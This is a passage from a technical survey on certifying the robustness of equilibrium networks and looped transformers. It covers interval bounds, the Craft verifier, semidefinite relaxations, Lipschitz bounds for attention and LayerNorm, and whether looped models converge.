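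*Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) gives a version that works under a looser condition. It keeps the whole diagonal of W in the first term, including the negative entries, so the equation for a coordinate's lower limit contains that lower limit and not the coordinate's upper limit. The equation for one coordinate can be written as zᵢ = σ(wᵢᵢzᵢ + r), where r collects everything else. When wᵢᵢ is below 1, this equation has one solution for each r, and the solution never falls as r rises. The lowest r therefore gives the lowest zᵢ, which is why the feedback term can use the lower limit even when wᵢᵢ is negative.

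With this change, the NEMON condition μ(W) < 1 also guarantees that the enlarged equation has exactly one solution. An averaged iteration reaches it, shrinking the error in every round by at least the factor

1 − (1 − max(μ(W), 0)) / (1 + d),

where d is the size of the most negative diagonal entry of W, or zero if there is none. Solving for both limits takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. With equal weights ηᵢ, the limits are never looser than NEMON's global bound, because the enlarged network satisfies the same condition with the same μ.

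The two-coordinate network shows how much the diagonal matters. Müller and colleagues derived its weights from a network with W = [[−4, −1], [1, −4]] and U = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] by taking a damped step of size 0.1, which leaves the fixed points unchanged. For the ball of radius 0.05, applying the W⁺/W⁻ equation to this undamped network gives lower limits of 0 and upper limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so y lies somewhere between −1.2 and 0.8. The equation also has a second, meaningless solution in which both upper limits are 0.05 below the lower ones. Keeping the diagonal together gives one solution:

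- z₁ between 0.098 and 0.148
- z₂ between 0.060 and 0.110
- y between −0.012 and 0.088

The range for y still includes 0. Both ReLUs stay active throughout the ball, so these limits are exactly as wide as NEMON's bound with L = 1. (The earlier ℓ2 certificate, with its ℓ∞ radius of 0.068, does cover the ball.)

Tighter limits on z₁ and z₂ would not help. The lowest value z₁ actually takes is 0.104, at the input (0.15, 0.45), and the highest value of z₂ is also 0.104, at (0.15, 0.55). The tightest possible box therefore proves only that y is at least 0. No single input produces both extremes, because x₂ would have to be both 0.45 and 0.55, but a box bounds z₁ and z₂ separately and so still includes this combination.

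A similar loss occurs at the output when a verifier bounds each score separately. Suppose one score is z₁ + z₂ and the other is z₂, with z₁ between 0.2 and 0.3 and z₂ between 0 and 1. The ranges of the two scores overlap, but the first score is always at least 0.2 higher. Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues subtract the rows of G first and bound the difference between the scores directly. The score y in the example is already such a difference, so this step doesn't tighten its bound.

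### Training a network for its own intervals

Interval limits take little enough computation to be calculated at every training step, and a network can learn weights that make them tight. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 state coordinates this way on MNIST. They trained normally for the first ten passes through the data. Over the next ten, they gradually raised the radius to 0.1 and the weight on the worst-case loss, which is computed from the lower limits on the leads, to 0.75.

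At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the trained network had 83.1% certified accuracy and 85.8% accuracy under attack, so the verifier left fewer than 3% of the images undecided. The same network trained without the worst-case loss had 0% certified accuracy and 8.0% accuracy under attack. Checking all 10,000 test images took 11.3 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the Lipschitz bound.

CerDEQ applies interval training to larger images. It stacks three equilibrium layers for CIFAR-10. Training keeps ‖|W|‖ below 1 by making the weight matrix orthogonal and then dividing it by √n, where n is the number of input channels times the number of weights per channel. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, CerDEQ reached a certified accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 33.1% for Wei and Kolter's model. With only 70 training passes, it reached 32.8%, compared with 31.2% for an ordinary seven-layer network with the same number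 of parameters. On Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.6%.

Infinite depth probably contributes little to these gains. With 64 channels and 3 by 3 convolutions, for example, n is 576, and the convolution can pass on at most an eighth of any change in the state. The remaining error then shrinks at least eightfold in every round, so the network is close to an ordinary one with a few layers. *CerDEQ* shows that the equilibrium form avoids one problem of interval training, the rapid widening of intervals as layers are added to an ordinary network. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) still criticises interval methods because errors accumulate with depth. In an equilibrium layer, keeping ‖|W|‖ below 1 limits this accumulation but also makes the feedback weak.

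### Sets that a solver step maps into themselves

Craft, a verifier by Müller and colleagues, uses more flexible sets and never joins them. Let g be one step of a convergent solver, such as Peaceman–Rachford splitting. From a set S, Craft computes a set S′ that contains g(x, s) for every input x in the ball and every state s in S. It repeats this until S′ lies inside S, at which point S′ contains the fixed point of every input in the ball.

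This holds because, for any input in the ball, a solver started from any state in S enters S′ on its first step. Since S′ is part of S, every later step also ends in S′. The solver converges, so these states approach a fixed point, and that fixed point lies in S′ because S′ includes its own boundary. Since the fixed point is unique, it is the one from which the network computes its output.

For the sets that Craft uses, the guarantee requires the fixed point to be unique but doesn't require the iteration to converge. These sets are convex and bounded, and by Brouwer's theorem a continuous function that maps such a set into itself has a fixed point there. In one test, Müller and colleagues used forward-backward splitting alone and obtained containment only for step sizes outside the range of guaranteed convergence, so they marked the 26 resulting certificates as lacking a formal guarantee.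 By Brouwer's theorem, containment at these step sizes still proves that S′ contains the fixed point for each input. If the fixed point were not unique, S′ would contain at least one for each input, but another could lie outside it and give a different class.

The first set that passes the containment test is often too loose to certify anything, so Craft applies further steps to tighten it. These steps are sound even if the new sets no longer lie inside the old ones. If a set contains the fixed point z* of an input x, the next set contains g(x, z*), which equals z*. With forward-backward splitting, the step size can change between steps, because z* is a fixed point whatever the step size. Peaceman–Rachford has to keep the same step size, because its auxiliary vector converges to a value that depends on it. On the 87-coordinate MNIST network, at a radius of 0.05, Craft certified 30 of 100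 images, but none when Müller and colleagues required the final set to lie inside its predecessor.

For the two-coordinate network, the whole procedure fits into a few lines. Describe the state by p = z₁ − z₂, which is the score y, and q = z₁ + z₂. As long as both ReLUs are active, one round gives

p′ = 0.5p − 0.1q + 0.2x₁

q′ = 0.1p + 0.5q + 0.2x₂.

We start with a box in p and q with half-width r, centred on the fixed point for x = (0.2, 0.5). Changing each input entry by up to 0.05 adds at most 0.01 to the half-width, so the next box has half-width 0.6r + 0.01. If r = 0.03, the new half-width is 0.028, so the new box lies inside the old one. Then y is at least 0.0385 − 0.028 = 0.010 for every input in the ball, which certifies the decision. Further rounds shrink the half-width towards 0.025 and raise the lower bound on y to 0.013, close to the true minimum of 0.015. The earlier box failed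 only because its sides were parallel to the z₁ and z₂ axes.

A set can also be too small to pass the test. By the same formula, a half-width of 0.02 leads to 0.022, so the new box sticks out of the old one. Craft starts from the fixed point of the central input alone. In this example, the half-width would grow through 0.01, 0.016 and 0.0196 towards 0.025, and no box would contain the next one. Craft therefore enlarges its sets slightly until one of them passes. Without this step, it found a valid set for only 50 of the 100 MNIST images and certified 9.

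### Making the containment test affordable

A zonotope is a set of the form a + Aν, where a is its centre, the columns of A are direction vectors, and each entry of ν ranges from −1 to 1. A box is a zonotope with directions along the axes, and the tilted box in p and q is another example. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix gives another zonotope exactly, but a ReLU whose input could have either sign has to be approximated. The verifier replaces it with a straight line plus an error term. Each error term adds a column to A, so the description grows from round to round.

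Deciding exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete. For p state coordinates, the known approximate test takes on the order of p⁶ operations, or 64 trillion for 200 coordinates. Müller and colleagues introduced the CH-Zonotope to avoid this cost. It has the form

a + Aν + diag(b)η,

where A is an invertible p × p matrix and the entries of η also lie between −1 and 1. The last term is an ordinary box that absorbs the ReLU errors. From time to time, Craft replaces all the directions it has accumulated with p new ones, scaled so that the new set contains the old.

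Because A is invertible, Craft can express any other direction in terms of the columns of A. A second set with centre a′, directions A′ and box widths b′ lies inside the first if, in every coordinate,

|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹ diag(max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b))|1 ≤ 1,

where 1 after a matrix stands for the vector of ones. The first term adds up how much of each outer direction the inner set needs. The second does the same for a shift of the centre or extra box width that the outer box does not already cover. For the tilted boxes above, the second term is 0 and the first is 0.028/0.03 = 0.93. The test takes on the order of p³ operations, about 8 million for 200 coordinates. It can miss a containment but never reports a false one.

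The flexible directions are essential for certification. When Müller and colleagues restricted Craft to boxes, it found a valid set for all 100 images on the 87-coordinate network but certified none of them. When they removed the box part instead, Craft still certified 30 images, but it found containment for a much narrower range of solver settings.

Craft's bounds apply to the exact fixed points, so the certified lower bound on the lead must exceed √2·e, the allowance for solver error given earlier.

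Region bounds can also cover a whole input space. Müller and colleagues trained a monDEQ with 100 state coordinates to imitate a lookup table for aircraft, which recommends one of five actions based on an intruder's position and heading. They divided the relevant inputs into small regions, ran Craft on each, and certified the recommendation over 82.8% of the space. In the slice they plotted, the uncertified inputs lay mostly along the decision boundaries, where no certificate is possible. They also included a small pocket surrounded by inputs for which a strong right turn was certified. Testing individual points can easily miss this kind of irregularity.

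### ReLU as a set of polynomial constraints

Chen and colleagues avoid iteration altogether by describing the fixed points with inequalities. A number z equals ReLU(v) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0.

Setting v = Wz + Ux + b in every coordinate describes the equilibrium equation exactly. The ℓ∞ ball adds one quadratic inequality per input entry. For each rival label, the verifier then maximises the rival's score minus the predicted label's score. If every maximum is negative, no input in the ball changes the predicted label.

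This problem is not convex, so Chen and colleagues relax it. They collect the number 1, the input entries and the state entries in one vector v, and replace the matrix of products vvᵀ with an unknown symmetric matrix M that has no negative eigenvalues and a 1 in its first entry. The problem's constraints all become linear in M. The true vvᵀ also has rank one, but they drop this requirement, which leaves a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The relaxed maximum is at least as high as the true one, so the method never certifies a fragile input, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

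Unlike Craft, this method does not depend on the fixed point being unique. Every fixed point of every input in the ball satisfies the constraints, so a negative maximum means they all give the same label. If an equilibrium network had several fixed points for an input, the certificate would hold for whichever one the solver found.

The size of M makes the computation slow. M has one row for each input entry and each state coordinate, plus one more, so MNIST with 87 state coordinates gives 872 rows. Each image requires solving up to nine such problems, one per rival label, and each takes about 150 seconds on a laptop. Chen and colleagues put the limit of their solver at around 5,000 rows.

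Two other methods use the same constraints but take less computation. The first bounds the Lipschitz constant over a large ball that contains all the test images. It needs a matrix of 1,937 rows, but the calculation took 25 minutes and only has to be done once for any number of images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, it certified 24 of 100 images, compared with 99 for the full method. The second finds a small ellipsoid that contains every possible list of scores. It takes about 500 seconds per image and certified 92 images at the same radius. At a radius of 0.05, the full method certified 24 images and the other two certified none.

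### How much the verifiers prove

Müller and colleagues ran Craft and the full semidefinite method on the same 87-coordinate network, which labels 99 of the first 100 MNIST test images correctly. Times are averages per correctly labelled image.

| ℓ∞ radius | Correct under attack | Certified, semidefinite | Time | Certified, Craft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 1,388 s | 99 | 1.4 s |
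| 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 1,187 s | 98 | 2.7 s |
| 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 600 s | 30 | 15.8 s |
| 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 388 s | 5 | 14.5 s |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 214 s | 0 | 9.8 s |

Craft is much faster and never certifies fewer images. At small radii it decides nearly every image. At a radius of 0.05 it leaves 45 images undecided, and nobody knows how many of them are robust rather than vulnerable to a stronger attack.

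Craft also works on larger networks, while interval methods reach larger radii when the network is trained for them:

| Method | Data | ℓ∞ radius | State coordinates | Accuracy | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | MNIST | 0.05 | 200 | 99% | 26% | 14.0 s |
| Craft | MNIST | 0.05 | 648, convolutional | 97% | 68% | 22.4 s |
| Intervals, trained for them | MNIST | 0.1 | 100 | – | 83.1% | 0.001 s |
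| Craft | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 200 | 63% | 22% | 16.8 s |
| Craft | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 800, convolutional | 55% | 29% | 41.1 s |
| CerDEQ | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | three layers | – | 35.3% | – |

Training affects certified accuracy more than the verifier's precision does. The MNIST network trained for its intervals has a far higher certified accuracy than the 87-coordinate monDEQ has with Craft, even at twice the radius. Craft is the better choice for a network that cannot be retrained. Its results on convolutional networks are encouraging, since it certified 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images that withstood the attack, but a state of 800 coordinates is still very small compared with a language model's.

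### Loops with a fixed number of rounds

If a looped model always runs R rounds, a verifier can treat them as R ordinary layers with shared weights and track a set of possible states from the starting state to the output. This doesn't require the iteration to converge or to have a unique fixed point, and it certifies the state the model uses after R rounds.

On the two-coordinate network, stopping early even makes the decision easier to certify. If we start from zero and use plain boxes in z₁ and z₂ for the ball of radius 0.05, each box again has half-width 0.6r + 0.01, where r is the half-width of the previous box. Then y can be off by twice the new half-width.

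| Rounds | y at the central input | Lower limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0.0180 |
| 3 | 0.0496 | 0.0104 |
| 4 | 0.0466 | 0.0031 |
| 5 | 0.0437 | −0.0024 |
| Fixed point | 0.0385 | −0.0115 |

Boxes certify the decision for any model that stops within four rounds, even if the stopping time depends on the input. From the fifth round on, they fail to certify it, although the decision never changes.

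The widths stay bounded here because |W| has norm 0.6. With the undamped weights, each round would multiply the width by 5 for as long as the ReLUs stayed active. Even a factor of 2 per round would make a set about four billion times wider after 32 rounds, the average number Huginn used in training. Fixing the number of rounds ensures that the verifier finishes, but the bounds are useful only if the block does not stretch the verifier's sets much each round.

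## Attention and normalisation inside a repeated block

The proofs for equilibrium networks assume a simple block. The state passes through one fixed matrix W, and an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 then acts on each coordinate separately. Looped transformers repeat a more complicated block. Their state is a list of vectors z₁, …, zₙ, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and a typical layer updates them in two steps:

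z′ᵢ = zᵢ + Att(LN(z₁), …, LN(zₙ))ᵢ

z″ᵢ = z′ᵢ + MLP(LN(z′ᵢ)).

LN stands for layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Attention mixes the tokens. It gives token i an attention score for every token j, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average:

sᵢⱼ = zᵢᵀMzⱼ, pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ), Attᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼNzⱼ.

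M and N are learned matrices, and the softmax turns scores into weights. In the score sᵢⱼ, token i is the query and token j is a key. Real models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and add their outputs.

The MLP is easier to handle than attention or LayerNorm. With ReLU, its layers fit the form z = σ(Wz + Ux + b) once the state includes their activations. GELU's slope goes slightly outside the allowed range.

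### Mixing and multiplication

Softmax violates the assumption that the activation acts on each coordinate separately. If two attention scores rise from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9), the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.525, 0.475), so the second weight falls although its score has risen. The uniqueness proof with the diagonal matrix Λ therefore does not apply, because it requires each output to move in the same direction as its own input.

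The proof with equal weights on all coordinates would still hold for softmax. It needs only the sum of the coordinate inequalities, and this sum is never negative for softmax because softmax is the gradient of a convex function and has a Lipschitz constant of ½. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves this constant for every ℓp norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, confirm it for ℓ2 and note that earlier papers had used 1. The equation z = softmax(Wz + c) would therefore have exactly one solution whenever I − W has a positive margin.

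Attention poses a more serious problem because it multiplies the state by itself. The scores contain products of two tokens, and the resulting weights multiply the tokens again. We can write the result as W(z)z, but the matrix W(z) depends on the state. In the networks of Gokhale and colleagues, W depended only on the input, so it stayed constant while the solver ran. In attention it changes in every round, and subtracting two fixed-point equations no longer leaves a single matrix times Δ.

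A one-dimensional example is enough to lose uniqueness. Let a token z attend to two fixed tokens, r and −r, with M = N = 1. Its attention scores are rz and −rz, so the output is

r · tanh(rz).

If the block returns this output as the new state, then for r = 2 it has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±2.

The same example shows why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. At z = 0 the slope of the output is r², which is 100 for r = 10 and 10,000 for r = 100. Since r is part of the input, no constant bounds the slope for all r. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this in general in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. A token at zero attends equally to all tokens, and its output changes at a rate that grows with their variance, because a small change in the query shifts the average faster between tokens that are further apart.

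Bounding the tokens restores a finite constant. If |r| is at most R, the slope with respect to z is at most R². Because this constant depends on R, a proof has to show that the tokens stay within that range in every round.

### LayerNorm amplifies small differences

LayerNorm bounds the norm of each token passed to attention. It subtracts the mean of the token's d entries and divides by √(v + ε), where v is their variance and ε is a small constant. It then applies a learned gain and bias. With a gain of 1 and no bias, the output has a Euclidean norm of at most √d.

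As in group normalisation, the division can amplify small changes. The factor is at most 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance of the entries. For ε = 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 1 at a variance of 1, 95 at 0.0001, and 316 when all entries are equal. Brau and colleagues write that the factor grows without limit as the variance approaches zero, which is true only if ε is zero. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) lists LayerNorm among the operations without a Lipschitz constant and calls it nonviable for certification. LayerNorm does have a Lipschitz constant when ε is positive, but a factor of 316 per normalisation is too large for a useful certificate.

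LayerNorm followed by attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, even though attention alone does not. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bound for attention on tokens of bounded norm that grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. For a head of width 64 whose weight matrices have norm 1, reading 1,000 tokens of 768 entries each, the bound is about 10,500. Multiplying by LayerNorm's constant of 316 gives about 3.3 million for one head in one layer. Typical tokens have a variance far from zero, which would give a smaller constant, but a certificate could use this only after proving it for every state that the loop can reach from the ball.

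### Bounding one head around one input

The verifiers of the previous section avoid global constants by following a set of states. For a transformer, they must bound an attention head's output when its tokens vary within given sets. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that the difficulty again comes from the product of query and key. Finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, if both vary in boxes and one is the query. Once the attention score between them can vary by a moderate amount, between 1.12 and 2, no efficient method can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

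If the query is fixed, the worst case can be computed exactly. The output in any chosen direction is a ratio,

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where hⱼ is what token j contributes in that direction. The ratio exceeds a number λ exactly when Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and then search for the λ at which the total is zero.

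Trying every candidate for the query extends the method to lists of word substitutions. With ten candidates for each of 20 words, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but the method needs only about 2,000 attention scores. This works for a head that reads the words directly, but after one attention layer, each token's vector also depends on the other words. In a loop, queries and keys then change together in almost every round, which is the hard case.

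Ataei's certificate for moving queries relaxes the products as the semidefinite method for monDEQs does. The certificate's error shrinks with the square of the radius. On the heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, the certificate was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN, a standard method that propagates linear bounds. These tests changed each head's normalised input tokens, so they cover neither LayerNorm nor the composition of several layers.

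Yudin and colleagues derive a simpler local bound. They show that the derivative of a head has norm at most

‖N‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖Z‖²‖M‖ · maxᵢ ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖),

where Z contains the tokens, P contains the attention weights and pᵢ is the row of P for token i. The last factor is the sensitivity of the softmax. It is at most a(1 − a + b), where a and b are the two largest weights in the row. This is ½ if two tokens share the attention equally, about 0.04 for weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.001 if 1,000 tokens have equal weights. In the example with r = 2, the slope is 4 at z = 0, where the two tokens share the attention, but only about 0.005 at the outer fixed points, where one token receives nearly all of it.

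A derivative at one input does not certify the whole ball, because the attention weights change within it. Yudin and colleagues point out that continuity extends the bound to a neighbourhood of the input, but does not determine its size. Ataei's results provide the missing step by limiting how much the weights can change. If each attention score stays in an interval of width at most Δ, every weight stays within a factor exp(Δ) of its value when all scores are at the midpoints of their intervals. For Δ = 0.1, that is a change of at most about 10%.

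### Attention with a smaller constant

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, sᵢⱼ = −‖Qzᵢ − Kzⱼ‖²/√w, where w is the width of the head. If Q and K are equal, the resulting attention has a Lipschitz constant, and their bound on it holds for tokens of any size. In ℓ2, the bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. For the head above, with 1,000 tokens and weight norms of 1, the bound is 74 instead of 10,500. However, making Q and K equal also means that a token can never give another token more weight than it gives itself, because its distance to itself is zero.

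LipsFormer, an architecture that Brau and colleagues describe, compares tokens by the cosine of the angle between them, which stays between −1 and 1. It also replaces LayerNorm with a version that only centres the entries, and gives the residual branches smaller weights. Computing the cosine involves dividing by the vectors' lengths, which causes the same problem as LayerNorm when the vectors are short. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's official code sets the protective constant in this division to zero, which may rule out any bound.

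A third design recovers part of the monotone structure. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the update

x⁺ = x − η Σⱼ pⱼAyⱼ, with pⱼ proportional to exp(xᵀAyⱼ),

where x is the query and the yⱼ are the tokens it reads, its context. The sum is the gradient with respect to x of the function log Σⱼ exp(xᵀAyⱼ), which is convex. Its second derivative is the covariance of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights, so it is never larger than the largest ‖Ay‖². A gradient step with η at most 2/max‖Ay‖² therefore never increases the distance between two queries. The SLL layers discussed earlier have the same form, with an ordinary activation in place of the softmax.

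The design requires bounded tokens and uses the same matrix A for the scores and the values. Furuya and colleagues prove that, under these restrictions, networks built from it can still approximate any scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a finite Lipschitz constant in the context. Their guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1 covers changes to the query in a fixed context. In a loop, each token is both a query and part of the context, and all the tokens change together. For example, if the tokens are one-dimensional and all at zero, and A = −1, moving every token by a small δ moves every output by (1 + η)δ, so the update as a whole stretches distances.

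### Limiting the weights during training

Newhouse and colleagues control the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer. They remove LayerNorm, divide the attention scores by the width of the vectors instead of its square root, and divide GELU by its maximum slope, 1.1289. They replace each residual sum with a weighted average, in which the branch's weight is one divided by the number of layers. After every training step, they limit the norms of the weight matrices. To compute the Lipschitz bound, they first bound the size of the activations in each layer, then use that to bound how sensitive attention is to changes in its input.

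They trained a two-million-parameter model on Shakespeare's plays and 145-million-parameter models on internet text. The accuracies below are for predicting the next token, which is a single character in the Shakespeare model.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Proved Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 2 million | about 2 | below 2 | 60% |
| Internet text, 145 million | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
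| Internet text, 145 million | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Internet text, 145 million | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Internet text, LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Internet text, ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% |

The small model had a lower loss than a larger ordinary model (1.29 compared with 1.47), though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the larger model may be poorly tuned. At 145 million parameters, keeping the bound small reduces accuracy by almost half. The model that matches the ordinary transformer needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless for certification.

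That bound is probably far too high. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The limits on the weights help keep training stable, since the same architecture diverged without them.

Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because Newhouse and colleagues measure each vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. If the final scores cover a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a root-mean-square change of 0.01 could change a single score by more than 2. By the margin rule, a lead of 10 would then certify robustness only to root-mean-square changes of up to about 0.003 in the vectors that represent the words, which have size at most 1.

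### Certified transformers and convolutional networks

Two papers have certified image transformers at the same ℓ2 radii as convolutional networks, both using attention with a Lipschitz bound. Gupta and Verma (2023) used distance-based attention in *CertViT*, and *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* used OLSA. These results contradict a literal reading of Brau and colleagues' 2026 conclusion that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

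| Source | Data | ℓ2 radius | Certified, convolutional | Certified, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Verma | MNIST | 1.58 | 61.3% | 54.5% |
| Gupta and Verma | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.1% | 33.1% |
| Gupta and Verma | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 25.4% | 9.1% |
| Gupta and Verma | Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification* | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 66.9% | 56.6% |
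| *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification* | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 38.3% | 28.4% |

The statement holds for certified accuracy, where transformers are behind in every row. The OLSA results are the strongest counterexample to the literal claim. That transformer reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10, level with the 56.2% of the best equilibrium network of Havens and colleagues. Attention accounts for much of its gap to the convolutional network. When the researchers replaced attention with fixed mixing weights and left the rest of the layer unchanged, certified accuracy rose to 62.6%.

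Gupta and Verma's figures call for more caution. They report a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their small convolutional network than the 64.8% reached by the SLL network, which has 236 million parameters. They also use 1.12 as the maximum slope of GELU, but the true value is about 1.129. Over 12 layers, this can make the Lipschitz bound up to 10% too small, so their transformer certificates are not strictly proofs. On ImageNet, they obtained nonzero certified accuracy for only two of 14 pretrained transformers, 21.7% and 17.3%. Both are among the smallest, with about five million parameters each.

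Some certified models with a transformer-like design contain no attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certified "vision transformer" that instead shifts features between neighbouring positions. LipNeXt does the same, and Hu and colleagues say they avoided attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". LipNeXt's ImageNet results therefore don't show that transformers with attention can be certified at that level.

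### What repetition does to the bound

Suppose that one of these methods yields a bound for a block. Let q be the largest factor by which the block can stretch a change in the state, and let B be its sensitivity to the input when the state is fixed. The round-by-round bound given earlier for equilibrium networks then applies, with q and B in place of ‖W‖ and ‖U‖. From a fixed starting state, the state after T rounds moves by at most

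B(1 + q + q² + … + qᵀ⁻¹) = B(1 − qᵀ)/(1 − q)

times the change in the input, or BT if q = 1. The block z⁺ = qz + Bx attains this bound, so nothing better follows from q and B alone. For B = 1:

| q | T = 4 | T = 32 | T = 64 | T without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 64 | unbounded |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 201 | 4,450 | unbounded |
| 2 | 15 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | unbounded |

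A q of 1.1 does little harm over four rounds, but the certified radius shrinks quickly in longer loops. If the matrix that maps the final state to the scores has norm 1, a lead of 10 certifies a radius of 0.73 at q = 0.9 and T = 32. At q = 1.1, the radius is 0.035 after 32 rounds and 0.0016 after 64. If the repeated block has four layers, as Huginn's does, q = 1.1 allows a factor of only 1.024 per layer.

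The formula applies to re-read loops. In a carry loop, if the starting state moves by at most B₀ times the change in the input, the state after T rounds moves by at most B₀qᵀ times that change. After 32 rounds, the factor B₀qᵀ is about 21B₀ at q = 1.1 and about 0.03B₀ at q = 0.9, but the second value is small only because the loop has removed almost all of the prompt's influence on the state.

Residual connections make q < 1 hard to prove. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so for z + g(z, x) this rule gives q = 1 + L_g, which is never below 1. Here L_g bounds the branch's sensitivity to the state. The weighted average (1 − α)z + αg(z, x) gives q = 1 − α + αL_g, which is below 1 exactly when L_g < 1. If B_g bounds the branch's sensitivity to the input, the bound for an endless loop is then B_g/(1 − L_g) for any α. If L_g = 1, then q = 1 and the bound grows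 by αB_g in every round.

These rules do not account for the sign of the branch's response. For g = −0.5z, adding the constants of the identity path and the branch gives q = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, although z + g halves the distance between any two points. So a value above 1 obtained this way does not show that a loop is unstable, and researchers have had to measure whether trained loops settle.

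## Whether looped transformers converge

A loop converges if repeating its block brings the state ever closer to a fixed point. Support for the claim that looped transformers converge can take four forms, from strongest to weakest: a proof that covers every state, a proof that assumes the block contracts, a training penalty that discourages instability, and an observation that a trained model's updates shrink. None of the works below proves convergence for every state. Existing proofs that cover every state show only that the loop stays bounded and has at least one fixed point.

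### What holds for every state

Parcae's stability comes from how it treats the old state. Prairie and colleagues write the update as

z⁺ = Dz + Be + g(z, e),

where e is the encoded prompt, B is a learned matrix and g contains the transformer layers. D is diagonal, and its entries set the share of each coordinate that survives to the next round. Each entry has the form exp(−Δ·exp(a)), with a learned number a and a positive step size Δ, so it lies between 0 and 1 whatever happens in training.

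The constraint makes training much more robust. A comparable looped model without it trained successfully only at the lowest of five learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.001. With its state normalised, that model trained successfully at the lowest two. Parcae, which also normalises the encoded prompt, succeeded at all five. In a separate test, constraining D alone fixed training for a 140-million-parameter model that had previously diverged.

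But the constraint doesn't limit g. For the full loop, a spectral radius of D below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence, although *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls it necessary. Take a one-dimensional loop near a fixed point at 0. If D = 1.2 and g is −0.5z, each round multiplies the state by 0.7, so the loop converges. If D = 0.5 and g is 0.7z, each round multiplies the state by 1.2, so it moves away from the fixed point. Blayney and colleagues measured radii between 0.45 and 0.52 in three pretrained models converted into loops, but these values don't measure the effect of g.

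In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), Buehlmaier proves what the constraint does achieve in a small Parcae-like model. Every path through g passes through a LayerNorm, whose output is bounded, so the size of g never exceeds some constant C. If d is the largest entry of D, the state after t rounds has size at most

dᵗ‖z⁽⁰⁾‖ + C(1 − dᵗ)/(1 − d).

The loop therefore maps the ball of radius C/(1 − d) into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point there. Parcae uses RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm's output is also bounded, so the argument should still apply.

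In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar bound for FPRM, a seven-million-parameter model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku. FPRM uses pre-norm, which normalises the input of each branch but not the residual sum, so the sum grows from round to round unless something limits it. Many looped models limit it with post-norm, which normalises the sum, but Movahedi and colleagues find that post-norm models make poor use of extra depth. FPRM instead multiplies the running sum by α₁ < 1 at every attention or MLP step. At the end of each round, it multiplies the state by α₂ < 1 and adds the input x again. With matching weights on the other terms, any state the loop settles on has size at most ‖x‖ + α₂c, where c bounds the output of each attention or MLP step.

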